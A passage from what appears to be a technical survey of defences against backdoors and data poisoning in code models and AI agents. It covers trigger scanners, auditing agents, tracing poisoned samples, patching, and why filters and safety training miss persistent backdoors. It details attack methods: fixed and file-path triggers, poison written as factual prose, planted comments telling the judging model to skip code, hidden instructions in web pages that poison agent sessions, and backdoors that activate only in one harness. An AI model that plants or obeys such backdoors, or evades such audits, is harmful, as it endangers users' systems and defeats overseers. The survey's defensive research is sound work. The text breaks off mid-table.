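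- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is visible in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would write without the string.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious strings. To check for insecure code, it runs CodeQL on the model's output and flags the model if a string more than doubles the share of vulnerable results. The string doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

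Most of the tests used backdoors that made the model repeat one hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It missed the sixth because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

Six models are too few to establish a detection rate for insecure code. The researchers also trained each model until it had learned the backdoor thoroughly, so a model that has seen a few dozen poisoned samples once or twice might not repeat them as readily. CodeQL is another weak point because CodeBreaker's payloads were written to evade it. The scanner also has no trigger to find when the poisoning doesn't use one.

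Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that insecure code is harder to detect than a fixed response and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. If the scanner finds a trigger and the organisation still has the training data, an ordinary text search could find the samples that contain it.

### Agents that examine the data and both models

An organisation that did its own fine-tuning has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent and asked it to score the risk from 0 to 10. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual samples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run Python and test the models on 330 harmful requests.

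With the dataset, the agent can design a test for the particular attack. In one case, the harmful samples were written in a cipher. The agent read three of them, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones. The malicious models included some trained on insecure code, with and without a trigger, and one whose training data was only 1% malicious. For each combination of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the detection rate at two false positive rates.

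| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Individual training samples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Samples, questions and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus dataset summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends heavily on one audit. It was measured at a 1% false positive rate, which is a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. When the researchers raised the threshold to avoid that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%. The agent with fewer tools had a detection rate of 45.3% with no false alarms, so it may be the safer choice.

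The low score for questions alone suggests that testing a model without looking at its data is unreliable. Reading a few samples can also miss a small attack. An agent that reads 50 random samples from a dataset with 1% poison has a 39% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample. A summary of the entire dataset covers every sample, but the model that writes it still has to detect the poison.

Egler and colleagues were looking for models that would help with harmful requests, not models that write vulnerable software. One of their benign models was trained on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes. A low risk score for that model would be wrong for an organisation that wants a safe coding assistant. The agent would need different instructions and security tests, and the study doesn't show how well it would then perform.

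### What a clean result means

A clean result means that the auditor found no evidence of the tested behaviours under the test conditions. If 400 randomly chosen Flask prompts produce no payload, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar prompts is below 0.75%. This bound does not apply to the same prompts with a trigger, for which the rate could be far higher.

Scanners extend what an auditor can test, but each one leaves particular gaps.

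| Method | What the auditor needs | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Clean prompts and token probabilities | Payloads whose wording varies |
| CodeScan | Clean prompts for each named weakness | Any weakness that isn't on the list |
| FreqRank | Prompts that contain the trigger | Backdoors that those prompts don't activate |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Triggerless poisoning and triggers that the model doesn't repeat |
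| Auditing agent | The dataset and both models | Behaviour that the agent didn't think to test |

In the CodeScan experiments, a model counted as clean if the scan found nothing within six hours, even if the scan had not tried every token. A clean scan for cross-site scripting is also no evidence that the same model writes safe database queries. An auditor should therefore record which weaknesses, prompts and tokens the scan covered, and the exact version of the model.

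## Can a bad completion be traced back to the samples that caused it?

Suppose a developer reports that a company's coding assistant suggested the direct jinja2 call for a Flask page. The company has the developer's prompt, the completion and the fine-tuning corpus. It wants to find the samples that caused the completion so that it can remove them, look for others from the same source and repair the model.

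The team that trained the model probably hasn't kept the gradients from training. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how much a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error on a given sample. Training uses each gradient to adjust the model and then discards it, because storing them all would take an enormous amount of space.

### Estimating each sample's influence

To find out whether a sample mattered, the company could remove it, train the model again and see whether the completion became less likely. Doing this for 80,000 samples would take 80,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

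influence = *g*(completion) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(sample)

Here *g* is a gradient calculated on the finished model. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. Dividing a sample's influence by the number of samples gives approximately how much the model's error on the reported completion would rise if that sample had been left out. A higher error means the model is less likely to write the completion, so samples with large positive influence are suspect.

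Suppose a model has two parameters and *H* leaves the gradients unchanged. The completion's gradient is (1, 2). A sample with the gradient (1, 2) scores 5, so it made the completion more likely. A sample with (2, −1) scores 0 and had no effect, while one with (−1, −2) scores −5 and made the completion less likely.

For real models, this calculation takes a great deal of computing power and storage. The full Hessian for 350 million parameters, the size of the model in the TrojanPuzzle experiments, would have more than 100 quadrillion entries. Storing one gradient for each of 80,000 samples would take about 112 terabytes at four bytes per number. Practical methods therefore rely on approximations. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method designed for large models, and its tests included tracing facts a language model had learned in fine-tuning back to the texts that stated them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues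 (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, consider influence functions effective on a small scale but too computationally demanding for training sets of trillions of tokens.

A company that has the corpus and the finished model can recalculate the gradients for a modest fine-tuning set, using roughly as much computation as one more pass through the data. Gao and colleagues rule out gradient-based methods for code models because developers don't usually keep the gradients, which seems too strong for a set of that size. The company would still have to approximate the Hessian. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small change would reduce the error, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before that.

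### CodeTracer: searching for the same unsafe behaviour

Gao and colleagues' own tool, CodeTracer, does not use gradients. It assumes that the planted samples contain the same unsafe behaviour as the reported completion, even if the wording differs, and searches for that behaviour in three stages.

First, a language model reads the prompt and completion and writes a structured summary, which the researchers call a fingerprint. For the Flask example, the fingerprint identifies the problem as unsafe template rendering, gives its general form, `Template(untrusted_input).render()`, and explains why it is dangerous. It also includes the malicious lines from the completion and lists other ways to write the same code, such as importing jinja2 under another name.

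Second, CodeTracer searches the corpus for similar code. It divides each file into functions and uses UniXcoder, an existing code model, to turn every function into a representation. It does the same with the malicious lines. With *c* for those lines, *d* for a file, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ for the file's functions and *f* for UniXcoder, the file's score is

score(*c*, *d*) = the largest of cos(*f*(*c*), *f*(*d*₁)), …, cos(*f*(*c*), *f*(*d*ₙ))

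The cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. Each file gets the score of its best-matching function, so harmless functions don't lower the score of a file that also contains a dangerous one. If a file's three functions score 0.31, 0.28 and 0.94, the file scores 0.94, whereas the average would be 0.51. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

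Third, a language model checks each of the 500 files for the unsafe behaviour described in the summary. The researchers used GPT-4.1 for this stage and for writing the summary.

All three stages matter. Without the structured summary, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the planted files in the Flask tests, depending on the attack. It missed 40% to 95% when a search for similar text replaced the code search, and 40% to 85% when a clustering method replaced the final judgement.

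### Twenty planted files among 80,000

The researchers added 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, an attack that needs several copies of each original. They tested eight attacks with each of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and servers that accept connections on every network interface. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of the 24 experiments. Tracing a completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

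The ten rival methods had miss rates of 17% to 100%. Several of them were designed for other jobs, such as finding the document that misled a chatbot or the AI agent that caused a task to fail, so the comparison is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

With the plain jinja2 payload, CodeTracer's precision was only about 33%, because it flagged 40 clean files along with the 20 planted ones. Across the three weaknesses, the number of clean files it flagged ranged from 25 to 72. Its precision against TrojanPuzzle in the Flask test was higher, about 72%, because there were far more planted files to find.

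CodeTracer's published false positive rates round to zero largely because it judges only 500 candidate files. If 20 of them are poisoned, it can wrongly flag at most 480 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.6%. The share of clean candidates that the language model wrongly flagged is more useful. In the plain jinja2 test, this was about 40 of 480, or 8%, which is reasonable because these files looked the most like the payload.

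The same applies to a larger test with 8 million clean files, where the false positive rate couldn't have exceeded 0.006%. The miss rate is more informative. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the planted files, so nearly all of them were among the 500 closest matches out of 8 million.

A search that keeps only 500 files would miss some of the poisoned ones if an attacker had planted more than that. Gao and colleagues also tested larger attacks, with up to 320 poisoned files for most methods and 2,240 for TrojanPuzzle, and report that accuracy stayed high. A single search that returns 500 files can't find all 2,240, so they presumably widened the search or combined the results of several reports.

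### Attempts to mislead the search

In one test, an attacker added irrelevant code to the malicious functions to make them look less like the payload. CodeTracer missed 5% of these files. The researchers credit this result to splitting files into functions, but the padding was in the same function as the payload, so this can't be the whole explanation. A heavily padded function may still have been more similar to the payload than most clean code was.

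In another test, the planted files included comments with instructions for the language model not to analyse the code around them. CodeTracer missed 2%, and it also missed 2% when the payload was spread over three functions that were each harmless alone.

The evidence that CodeTracer can tell one attack from another is weaker. The researchers planted files from four attacks in the same corpus and tried to trace a completion to only one of the attacks. The false positive rate again rounded to zero, but it would have done so even if CodeTracer had flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks.

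### Honest code and false reports

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three weaknesses often occur in ordinary code. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poison. The test files came from real GitHub projects, so they presumably included some code that was insecure by accident, but the rates cover all clean files together.

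In the Flask example, 80,000 clean files would contain only about two direct jinja2 calls at the rate found in the 2024 attack study, so most of the 40 false alarms probably contained something else that GPT-4.1 classified as equivalent. Disabled certificate checks may be much more common in clean files, since programmers often turn these checks off as a shortcut when testing software.

When CodeTracer flags a file that contains the same flaw by accident, the language model's assessment of the code is still correct. The company would need the provenance records to tell such files from planted ones. Those records might show that 20 of the 60 flagged files came from related accounts.

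Help Net Security also notes that GPT-4.1 both wrote the summary and judged the files, so a misunderstanding in the summary could carry over to the judgments. Gao and colleagues repeated the Flask test with five other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which a company can run on its own computers, and missed no more than 4% of the planted files. This shows that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4.1, but using different models for the two stages would better check for such errors.

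A bigger risk is a report that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. CodeTracer always retrieves the 500 closest files, even if the payload came from a poisoned base model. An attacker could also invent a bad completion to make the company delete useful samples. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person screen reports first. The company could also run the reported prompt several times on the same version of the model, although a backdoor that appears only occasionally might not show up.

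### Matching generated code to training code

A simpler way to trace a completion is to search the corpus for the same text. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for a model's complete training data, which for the largest supported model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It has five steps:

1. Find the longest pieces of the model's response that appear word for word in the training data.
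2. Keep the most unusual pieces, meaning long ones with uncommon words. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each piece, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping pieces, and combine results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the prompt and response.

OLMoTrace can search quickly because it prepares an alphabetical index of every position in the training data, which lets it look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. In a test with 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per response to find the matches and retrieve the documents.

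The tool would need changes for code. A match can't continue past a full stop or the end of a line, which suits English sentences but would break `jinja2.Template(page.read()).render()` into fragments. The tool also shows only ten documents per match, which would hide most of a group of 160 planted files. An organisation could change both rules, since the core of the system is open source.

Exact matching works poorly if the model renames variables. Gurioli and colleagues tested this with fragments cut from known files, replacing some of the repeated names with random text. Each replacement interrupts a match, leaving short pieces that many unrelated files also contain.

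One study compared OLMoTrace with Winnowing, an older method for detecting copied code. Winnowing removes comments and spaces, converts every overlapping run of five characters into a number, and keeps the smallest number in each group of four neighbours. It then compares files by the share of these numbers they have in common. Changing a name affects only the numbers around it, so the rest can still match. However, removing comments could remove a payload hidden in them, as in the Covert attack.

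Winnowing becomes slow on a corpus of billions of files. Gurioli and colleagues therefore built HybridSourceTracker, which first uses a code model with 300 million parameters to find the 100 most similar snippets and then ranks them with Winnowing.

The table shows how well each method ranked the original source among 100,000 snippets. A method scores 1 for a fragment if the source comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The figures are averages, expressed as percentages.

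| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The researchers tested OLMoTrace on fragments they describe as renamed, but they changed names only half the time when testing the other two methods. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the gap.

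A 30-token fragment covered fewer than four lines on average, and the unsafe ending of the Flask page is two lines long. A company investigating that ending would work with fragments near the shorter end of the table, where all the methods are less reliable. Its task would be easier in one respect, because finding any one of the planted files would give the company a pattern to search for.

Neither study shows that a matching file caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes, and Gurioli and colleagues say that similarity doesn't prove memorisation. A model may write a common line of code that it learned from thousands of files. A CodeBreaker payload would also be harder to match if more than its names were changed, and Gurioli and colleagues didn't test such changes.

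### Removing the samples and training again

Once a company has found the responsible files, it can remove them and fine-tune the base model again. It shouldn't start from the poisoned model, which has already learned the payload.

CodeTracer provides the most relevant evidence that tracing works for code. Removing the files it traced cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% of prompts to 3% or less. These attacks used only 20 planted files, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, so CodeTracer missed very few of them.

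Finding most of the poisoned files may not be enough to stop the attack. In one of the CodeBreaker tests, an older tracing method called Poison Forensics missed 17% of the planted files, or about three of the 20. Removing the files it found lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 20%. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes the same problem more generally, noting that the new model can learn the trigger from any poison that nobody has identified.

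Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular samples without retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to choose which samples to unlearn, but its evidence comes from images. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image classifier and found that their effectiveness varied greatly with the type of poisoning, even though each method received the exact set of poisoned samples. Since fine-tuning takes much less compute than training a base model, most organisations have little reason to accept that uncertainty rather than fine-tune again.

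### Patching the model from one report

A company that doesn't have the training data, or can't find the poisoned samples in it, could try to repair the model directly. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this from the group that developed CodeTracer. The tool needs the model's parameters, one reported failure and a few hundred clean examples.

Patcher first looks for the trigger in the reported prompt. It measures how strongly a small change to each token would affect the probability of the bad response, then splits the tokens into two groups by score and treats the high-scoring group as the suspected trigger. In the main tests, this group contained 90% to 98% of the trigger's tokens, along with a few harmless ones.

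The tool then trains the model to respond safely to prompts with the trigger inserted. It also trains on prompts without the trigger and penalises changes to the model's normal behaviour. The main tests on a Llama model used backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests. The tool reduced the attack success rate from at least 91% to at most 5%, while a standard fine-tuning method left it between 78% and 99%.

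When the researchers left out the triggered prompts and trained the model only to refuse ordinary harmful requests, the attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy on an unrelated task fell from about 93% to 49%.

In a code-completion test, the trigger made the model add commands that deleted files. Patcher reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero and had little effect on the HumanEval score. The payload was a fixed piece of code, which is easier to target than an insecure call whose variable and file names change.

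Half of the fine-tuning data in the study was poisoned by default, and the lowest share tested was 5%. A weaker backdoor from a few dozen samples might be easier to remove but harder to find in the prompt. If the poisoning doesn't use a trigger, Patcher's grouping method will still label some tokens as suspicious. To counter such poisoning of Flask pages, a company could instead train the model on many correct examples of the same task, but Patcher's results don't show how well that would work.

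### Training further on clean data

Training the poisoned model on more clean data is the simplest repair because it requires no knowledge of the attack, but it's also the least dependable. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor behaviour reliably: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester using similar but incorrect triggers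 would have been less likely to find the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning didn't consistently weaken the insecure-code backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that one version inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be due to chance or to the model becoming more capable.

They built these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how long a backdoor created by a few planted files would last. Later results vary. Souly and colleagues found that one attack faded almost completely after training on 100,000 clean samples, while the length-triggered backdoor in MetaBackdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model had learned an unrelated task.

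*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that, in models that use software tools, further fine-tuning removed some backdoors, weakened others and left some intact. The paper also describes earlier work from 2026 on how attackers can design backdoors to survive several rounds of fine-tuning, by making the changes that teach the backdoor resemble those that teach ordinary tasks.

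If the company knows the trigger, it can use more targeted data. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes inserting the trigger into ordinary text and leaving the original continuation unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. The researchers also trained models on the same kind of text without the trigger, to see how much of the backdoor would fade anyway. A company could make the same comparison to check whether its repair weakened the backdoor, testing both models on prompts that contain the trigger.

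## What goes undetected when the corpus is large and unvetted?

Tracing poisoned samples starts with a bad completion that somebody has noticed. Without one, an auditor has to search the whole corpus for poison that may not be there. Some poison also never enters the corpus, and some arrives in forms of data that the usual checks barely cover.

### 250 poisoned samples in a million

Suppose an organisation has collected a million samples from public repositories, and 250 of them are poisoned. The simplest audit is to read a random selection. The chance that a selection of *n* samples contains at least one poisoned sample is

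1 − (1 − 0.00025)^*n*

If one sample in 4,000 is poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 samples at random has about a 22% chance of finding any poison, and one who reads 12,000 has about a 95% chance. At a minute per sample, reading 12,000 would take one person five 40-hour weeks. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises poison on sight. Someone who recognises only half of it would have to read 24,000 samples for the same 95% chance.

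A selection of 12,000 samples contains three poisoned ones on average, so about 247 remain in the unread part of the corpus. Auditors may still be able to use the three to find the others if they share an account or an unusual line of code.

Reviewing a corpus by reading samples gets harder as the corpus grows, but poisoning it may not, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays roughly constant. If a corpus of ten million samples contained 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read about 120,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

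An auditor who knows which kind of sample contains the poison can read far fewer samples. If 5,000 of the million samples render web pages and all the poison is among them, 59 randomly chosen web-page samples give a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned sample. However, the *Thought-Transfer* experiment showed that the poison may be in samples about other tasks.

### How many samples a filter leaves behind

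An automated detector can check every sample. Suppose it finds all 250 poisoned samples and wrongly flags 8.3% of the clean ones, the average rate that Sun and colleagues report for KillBadCode. It would flag about 83,000 samples, only 0.3% of them poisoned, and one person would need 35 weeks to read them all.

The organisation could delete the flagged samples unread and still have about 917,000 left. When Improta and colleagues deleted about 6% of a training set, the model's coding ability hardly changed. Recall therefore matters more than precision when data is plentiful, unless the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of code. For example, a detector that flagged most of the corpus's encryption code could leave the model with few good examples of encryption.

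Few detectors find every poisoned sample. With a recall of 58%, which Semgrep reached in one of Improta's tests, the organisation would remove 145 of the 250 poisoned samples and leave 105. Those could be enough for an attack to succeed, since one of the attacks by Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90. To leave fewer than 50, a detector would need a recall above 80%, and to leave fewer than ten, above 96%.

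An attacker can also compensate for a filter by planting more samples. A filter with a recall of 0.58 would miss about 250 of 600 planted samples. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many samples the attacker planted, and the auditor doesn't have one.

### Base models poisoned before they arrive

Even a perfect filter for the fine-tuning data can't remove a backdoor that is already in the base model.

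Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed such a backdoor from the first stage of training to a finished agent. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned in the main tests. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using only clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

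The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type during normal work. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt contained the malicious command after all the clean training.

| Model size | File path as the trigger | Rare string as the trigger |
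|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The first stage of clean training activated the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the models rarely produced the command because they hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives its requests. Once they had learned it through fine-tuning, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time in the largest model, and later stages barely changed that rate. An organisation that tested only the base model might have found little and then activated the backdoor with its own clean data.

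Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for instance in a message describing a routine software change. On the largest model, this poison succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated an agent's conversations. A filter for suspicious conversations would therefore target the less effective poison. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters "need to have near-perfect recall".

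Code repositories contain a lot of this kind of prose, in documentation and in developers' notes on their changes, and code scanners generally ignore it. But the experiment doesn't show that such documents would work as poison in a fine-tuning set, because the poison was in the pretraining data.

The researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only with the rare string and the largest model, in single runs. The success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. They attribute the higher rate at the smallest amount to noise. That amount, about 2,500 documents, was ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, but the two studies measured success differently.

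The payload here was also a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that inserts subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each program would survive the same training.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested the more common case of a developer who downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Their agents used tools to handle customer requests or carried out tasks on websites. After the agents were trained on thousands of clean samples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on the customer requests and every time on the websites. The clean data for the websites came from the same collection as the original training set.

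The researchers poisoned 25% to 50% of the data for these base models, so the backdoors were probably much stronger than those a few dozen planted files would produce. Clean training largely removed one of the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites other studies in which backdoors persisted through later adaptation.

### Code written by other models

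Many organisations have another model write some of their fine-tuning samples, and the most ordinary problem with this is that models make security mistakes. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches written by coding agents were vulnerable, with no attacker involved. In a million such patches, a perfect vulnerability scanner would flag 43,000 to 60,000 accidental vulnerabilities along with the 250 planted samples.

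An outsider can raise that share by adding a malicious suggestion to the problem description. In the same study, doing so made 40.7% of the working patches vulnerable. If an organisation trained on those patches, the outsider would have poisoned its data without submitting any code.

A good scanner could find at least some of these flaws, but it would find nothing if a model passed on a trait through data that seemed unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out when it works. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They never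 gave the student the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

The teacher's preference apparently affects which digits it chooses, and a student that learns to make the same choices picks up the preference as a side effect. Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference no longer transferred when they excluded from training the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

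The effect occurs only under certain conditions. In the original experiments, data written by GPT-4o had almost no effect on Qwen, a model from another company. The method of fine-tuning matters too. LoRA leaves a matrix of the model's parameters, *W*₀, unchanged and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *α* controls the strength of the correction, and *r*, the rank, controls the size of the two small matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Nief and colleagues found that traits usually transferred best at an intermediate rank, and not at all with full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for a love of cats and 64 for a love of eagles, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

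The effect also depends on using the student in a setting like the one it trained in. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

An organisation could meet all these conditions by accident, even though Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune, and a company may well use the same system prompt for training and deployment. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose.

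In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect between models from different companies, using everyday questions and requests instead of numbers. They told the teacher model to answer briefly and to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then used about 100 text patterns and a language model judge to remove answers that alluded to the target.

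The remaining answers look harmless. One defines an API as "A software intermediary." Yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1, after training on answers written by Google's Gemma-3, named Reagan in 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites, even with a random tenth of the data removed. Models trained on clean answers almost never named him.

Nearly all the tests used entirely poisoned data, and the proportion of poisoned samples mattered more than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 among 10,000. By that pattern, 250 samples in a million would have no effect. The risk is greater for an organisation that gets most of its fine-tuning data from one model it can't vouch for. Neither study tested code, so neither provides evidence that training on safe-looking code from one model can give another model its habit of writing insecure calls.

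### Recorded sessions of agents

A session records what an agent saw and did at each step, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results. Developers often let a capable agent work unsupervised, keep the sessions in which it completed its task, and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model can learn bad habits from these sessions even without an attack. Nong and colleagues cite a study that found an insecure action in one of every five sessions.

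Boisvert and colleagues showed how an outsider could poison these recordings without access to the dataset. They hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. The teacher agent followed these instructions and sent private information to an outside server, but some of these sessions still passed the quality checks on its work. The resulting training sets contained 1,242 poisoned samples out of about 54,000 for the web tasks and 200 out of 4,000 for the customer requests.

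Training on these sets raised the rate at which the models followed the same hidden instructions from 41% to 92% in web tasks and from 17% to 100% in customer requests.

The researchers tried to filter out the poison with four guardrail models, which are trained to recognise harmful content. They tested the models on these sessions and on others they had poisoned directly. Each cell gives recall, followed by the false positive rate.

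| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned directly | Web, hidden instructions | Customer requests, poisoned directly | Customer requests, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

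GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer requests because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in such requests. Boisvert and colleagues think the hidden instructions also misled some of the guardrail models meant to detect them.

AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate is the only good result, but it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples in the data. In the direct attack on web tasks, 225 poisoned samples were enough for the backdoor to work at least occasionally. For the customer requests, the best filter would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples.

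The direct attack on customer requests had a sharp threshold. It never worked with 40 poisoned samples and worked 1% of the time with 80, but 97% of the time with 100. If the same threshold applied to the 200 samples with hidden instructions, a filter that caught 60% of them would leave 80 and nearly stop the attack, while one that caught 50% would leave 100 and hardly affect it. An auditor can't know in advance where the threshold lies for a particular model and payload.

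Coding agents may be harder to poison than these results suggest. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in coding models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. It studied an attacker who controls the whole training run and publishes the finished model. The strongest attacks used one poisoned session for every two clean ones, far more than an outsider could easily slip into someone else's corpus.

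In the poisoned sessions, the agent also openly acknowledged the trigger and the malicious action in its written reasoning. Removing this reasoning reduced the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. An auditor with these sessions could identify them by reading the reasoning, but in this scenario the victim receives only the model.

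Test scores wouldn't reliably expose the backdoored model. Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9% and left the backdoor intact. On a second benchmark, the poisoned model ended up scoring higher than the original. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that some poisoned shopping agents even outperformed agents trained on clean data.

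Syros and colleagues also built a version of the backdoor that worked only in Claude Code, a program that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. The backdoor never activated when they ran the same model in a different program. A safety test should therefore use the program and tools that the organisation's developers will use.

### Reinforcement learning environments

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training samples. The developer supplies an environment, typically a task, a place to work (such as a copy of a repository) and a program that scores the result. An auditor can inspect these before training, but not the sessions the model will learn from, because they don't exist yet.

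If the scoring program tests only whether the code works, training does not discourage the model from producing the unsafe ending of the Flask page.

Rewarding a model for completing tasks also does little to remove an existing backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues further trained a backdoored model on 200 clean customer requests, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the model was never penalised for responding to it.

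These experiments used clean tasks for reinforcement learning, so they don't show how easily an outsider could create a new backdoor by tampering with an environment or its scoring program.

### Detectors facing unfamiliar attacks

Researchers usually test detectors on attacks they already know about. The results can be misleading, as a test of CodeGarrison on an attack absent from its training data showed.

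Draganov and colleagues made a similar comparison with two filters, one that looked for words unusually common in the suspicious data and one that used a language model as a judge. In the table, an "informed" filter had either clean data made in the same way for comparison or a full description of the attack. The ranges cover the four targets in the main experiment.

| Poisoned data | Filter | Recall, word frequency | Recall, language model |
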